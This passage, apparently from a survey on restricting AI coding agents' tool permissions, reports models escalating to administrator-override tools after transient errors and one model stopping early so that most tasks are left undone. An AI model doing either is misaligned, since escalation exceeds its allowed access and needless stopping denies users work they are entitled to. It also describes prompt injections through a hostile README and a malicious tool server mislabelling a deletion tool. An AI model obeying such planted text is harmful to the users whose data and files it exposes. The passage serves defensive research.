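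| Argument | Which object, recipient or amount may the call name? | Only billing.py, and only the text in `invoice()` |
| Data | How much of the result does the model receive? | Matching log lines without customers' names |
| Delegation | What may a sub-agent do? | A sub-agent that looks for the function can search and read only |

The argument level can finally separate the edit the user wanted from the one in `quote()`:

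```
allow  replace_text
  path     = /work/app/billing.py
  old_text = "def invoice(amount):\n    rate = 0.20"
  new_text = "def invoice(amount):\n    rate = 0.21"
```

An attacker who plants text could not use this permission to change `quote()`. But whoever writes the rule has to know the edit in advance, which is possible for a tax rate but not for most bug fixes. A looser pattern for `new_text` would suit more tasks but also let more harmful edits through.

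All five levels still check calls one at a time, so they can miss harmful combinations of permitted calls. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting such combinations one of the main unsolved problems.

### Progent: a policy that can shrink by itself

Writing exact rules by hand for every request would take longer than many of the requests. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write the rules and use ordinary software to control how they change. In simplified form:

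```python
policy = write_policy(user_request)            # by a model
while task_is_unfinished():
    call = next_call()
    if not policy.allows(call):
        result = "Blocked by policy."
    else:
        result = run(call)
        proposal = update_policy(policy, result)   # by a model
        if is_subset(proposal, policy) or approved(proposal):
            policy = proposal
```

Progent checks each tool call against a policy, which is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. After a tool result arrives, a model proposes an updated policy. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one would not. If there is no such call, the new policy takes effect automatically. If there is one, the update needs approval, which the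 developer can leave to a person or set to automatic refusal or acceptance.

In the billing.py project, the first policy might allow only searching and reading. Once the model has found `invoice()`, Progent would need approval to add `replace_text` for that file. If the hostile README then led the policy-writing model to propose web access, the solver would detect another expansion. The check has to compare the sets of allowed calls rather than their sizes, because a proposal could remove two permissions while adding a dangerous one.

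Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for this kind of defence. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases in simulated office work, Slack, banking and travel (*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, 2025). It measures how often attacks succeed and how often the assistant completes the user's task. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the assistants stayed about as useful as before.

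Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, which suggests that prompts could be infrequent. But a benchmark cannot measure whether a tired user would approve an update they should reject. AgentDojo's four settings also don't include programming, where a task's needs are often harder to predict than those of a bank transfer.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) independently reran Progent with hand-written policies on the available AgentDojo domains, and no attack succeeded. Under attack, the assistant completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks, close to the results of the study's own rival system.

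*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes three criticisms of Progent. It controls tool calls but not the text of the final answer, so an injection could still mislead the user about the tax rate. Its guarantee depends on a correct policy, and people make mistakes when they write one. Hostile tool results could also lead the model to loosen the rules. The solver deals with this last problem only if a competent person or system reviews the expansions, so a developer who automatically accepts them all loses the protection.

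### AgenTRIM and CaMeL

Progent relies on tools doing what their names and parameters suggest. According to Surapani and colleagues, AgenTRIM first reconstructs and verifies the tools' interfaces offline, before any task begins. This verification matters most for tools from outside servers, whose descriptions may be careless or malicious. During the task, AgenTRIM offers the model only the tools that the current step needs and validates calls based on the task's status. Its developers also evaluated it on AgentDojo.

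An assistant can often decide on its steps before it reads anything a stranger wrote, and CaMeL builds on this. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains the basic method, called plan-then-execute. One component writes the whole plan from the user's request, and another carries it out. If the plan is to calculate a total and then e-mail it, the second component has only the calculator during the first step, so planted text cannot make it send an e-mail then.

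A fixed plan does not protect the data that passes between steps. If the plan is to summarise a web page and e-mail the summary to a manager, malicious text on the page can still add false statements or a harmful link to the e-mail. A stricter version uses two models. The privileged model makes the plan and never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text, has no tools and returns only data in a fixed format.

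CaMeL adds a record of where each piece of data came from. The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter executes it:

```python
text = read_file("README.md")                  # origin: README
rate = extract(text, "the new rate", float)    # origin: README
set_rate("billing.py", "invoice", rate)        # check origin first
```

Suppose the user asked for the rate stated in the README. The quarantined model extracts the number, and the interpreter tracks where it came from. Before `set_rate` runs, a policy checks whether a value from the README may go into billing.py, and it could require the user's approval. A planted instruction cannot add a fourth line that uploads a file, because the program is already written. It could still change the rate to 0.02, so the origin check is needed.

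This separation controls the influence of untrusted data more directly than Progent's rules do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts it with a sandbox that permits e-mail, where an injected prompt could make the assistant send private data in a plausible message. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because the language's flexible types and exceptions make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language with bounded loops.

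For a coding assistant, the main difficulty with CaMeL is planning in advance. A programmer seldom knows how to fix a bug before reading the code, but in CaMeL the model that decides what to do is not the one that reads untrusted code. The design seems much better suited to jobs with predictable steps, such as copying a rate from a document, than to open-ended debugging.

### Whether models choose modest tools

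Permissions set an upper limit, and a model may still use more power than it needs within that limit. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured this with ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 simulated tasks offers six tools that can all do the job, three ordinary ones and three with broader powers, such as an administrator's override. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, and a second call succeeds. The researchers counted how often a model used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones:

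| Model | All tasks (%) | Coding tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8 | 25.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 |

Errors were the main trigger for several of the models to switch to a more powerful tool. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. In one example, a small model got a "try again" error when enrolling a student in a course and immediately used a tool that forced the entry past all the checks. A coding assistant could similarly switch to the shell after `replace_text` returned an error.

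Ordinary safety training did not reliably help. Two models trained to refuse harmful requests became much better at refusing them, but one small model's rate fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because enrolling a student is a harmless request and the problem lies in how the model carries it out.

An instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry after errors reduced the problem, but less so as failures accumulated. The researchers then trained three small models on examples of good choices, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing with ordinary tools and penalised switching too early. The rate fell to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B and 18.9% for a 4B reasoning model. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use stayed at or above 95.8% of their earlier level. However, the training tasks followed the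 same pattern as the test, an error and then a successful retry, so part of the gain may not carry over to tools that fail in other ways.

### Telling the model how powerful each tool is

A simpler remedy is to put the information in the tool definitions. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all 544 tasks in October 2026 with labels such as "administer, cost 9/10" at the end of each description. They also tested the least-privilege instruction and the two together. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of tasks in which the model used a powerful tool too early, and the last two the percentage it completed without using one at all:

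| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both | Safely completed, neither | Safely completed, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
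| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

The content of the labels mattered, not just the extra text. Labels of the same form that gave a response time instead did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any model, and for DeepSeek they raised it by 12.1 points.

The early-use figures make the labels look more effective than they were. With labels alone, the share of tasks in which Qwen3.5-397B used powerful tools too early fell by 19.3 percentage points, but the share in which it used them later rose by 15.1 points. The model tried each ordinary tool once and then switched to a powerful one, although a retry would have worked. Adding the instruction, which tells the model to retry, led to many more safe completions. Even so, Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool at some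 point in 57.0% of tasks.

Llama's figures are low partly because it failed to finish many tasks. After an error, it often called tools that did not exist, and with labels its completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried the three ordinary tools, reported the errors and stopped. This was safe but left about 80% of the tasks undone. Newer models may behave differently from these. Parkinson and colleagues used a newer one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to write the labels.

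The Model Context Protocol lets a server annotate its tools, for example to mark one as read-only. These annotations are hints, because the protocol does not enforce them. A malicious server could mark a deletion tool as read-only, and a harness that skips approval for tools with that label would run it. An honest developer could also mislabel a tool, for example by marking a calculator as read-only when it uses `eval`, which can run code that changes files.

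Parkinson and colleagues found no study of whether assistants use these annotations. In a test of 100 tasks on two small models, their own labels kept most of their effect when 30% of the costs were random. Occasional mistakes may therefore not matter much when labels only guide a model, but they matter a great deal if the harness relies on the labels for permissions. A harness should take those labels from a trusted source and enforce the limits itself.

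### What tight rules cost

The main objection to restricting tool calls is that every rule takes away some of the freedom that makes an assistant useful. Developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) said that reducing risk often meant limiting the autonomy, tool use and open-ended goals that had made their products worth building.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) gives some idea of the size of the loss. It compares several defences on 76 AgentDojo tasks, all with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. AgentDojo's own tool filter has a model select the tools for a task in advance. With this filter, 6.5% of attacks succeeded. When there was no attack, the assistant completed 69.7% of tasks, about the same as without a defence. With the study's own list of allowed tools, the figures were 9.6% and 60.1%.

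The two results are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested their list by replaying recorded sessions and counted a task as failed whenever the list blocked a call the task needed. A live assistant might have found another way to finish the task, or another way to carry out the attack. The uncertainty ranges also overlap. The study's full system also checks each call's scope and has a model examine doubtful cases. It let through an estimated 2.0% of attacks, but the researchers do not claim that it beats the simple filter.

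Iyer and Babu propose an over-block rate to measure how much legitimate work a defence prevents. It is the share of tasks needing authorisation that fail because the assistant never received a tool it could legitimately have had. A defence that refuses every tool call would stop every attack but have a high over-block rate. The rate does not measure how often users are interrupted for approval, so a fair test would also count approval prompts.

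The tool filter and Progent stopped most attacks with little reported loss of usefulness, which is evidence against the strongest form of the objection. But these results come from office and banking tasks with fairly clear needs. In programming, whether a rule hinders the assistant depends on whether the task needs what the rule blocks. Denying access to `settings.local` does no harm when the user wants a new rate in `invoice()`. But if the billing program fails because of a wrong value in `settings.local`, the same rule prevents the assistant from finding the fault, and the user has to grant access or fix the file by hand.
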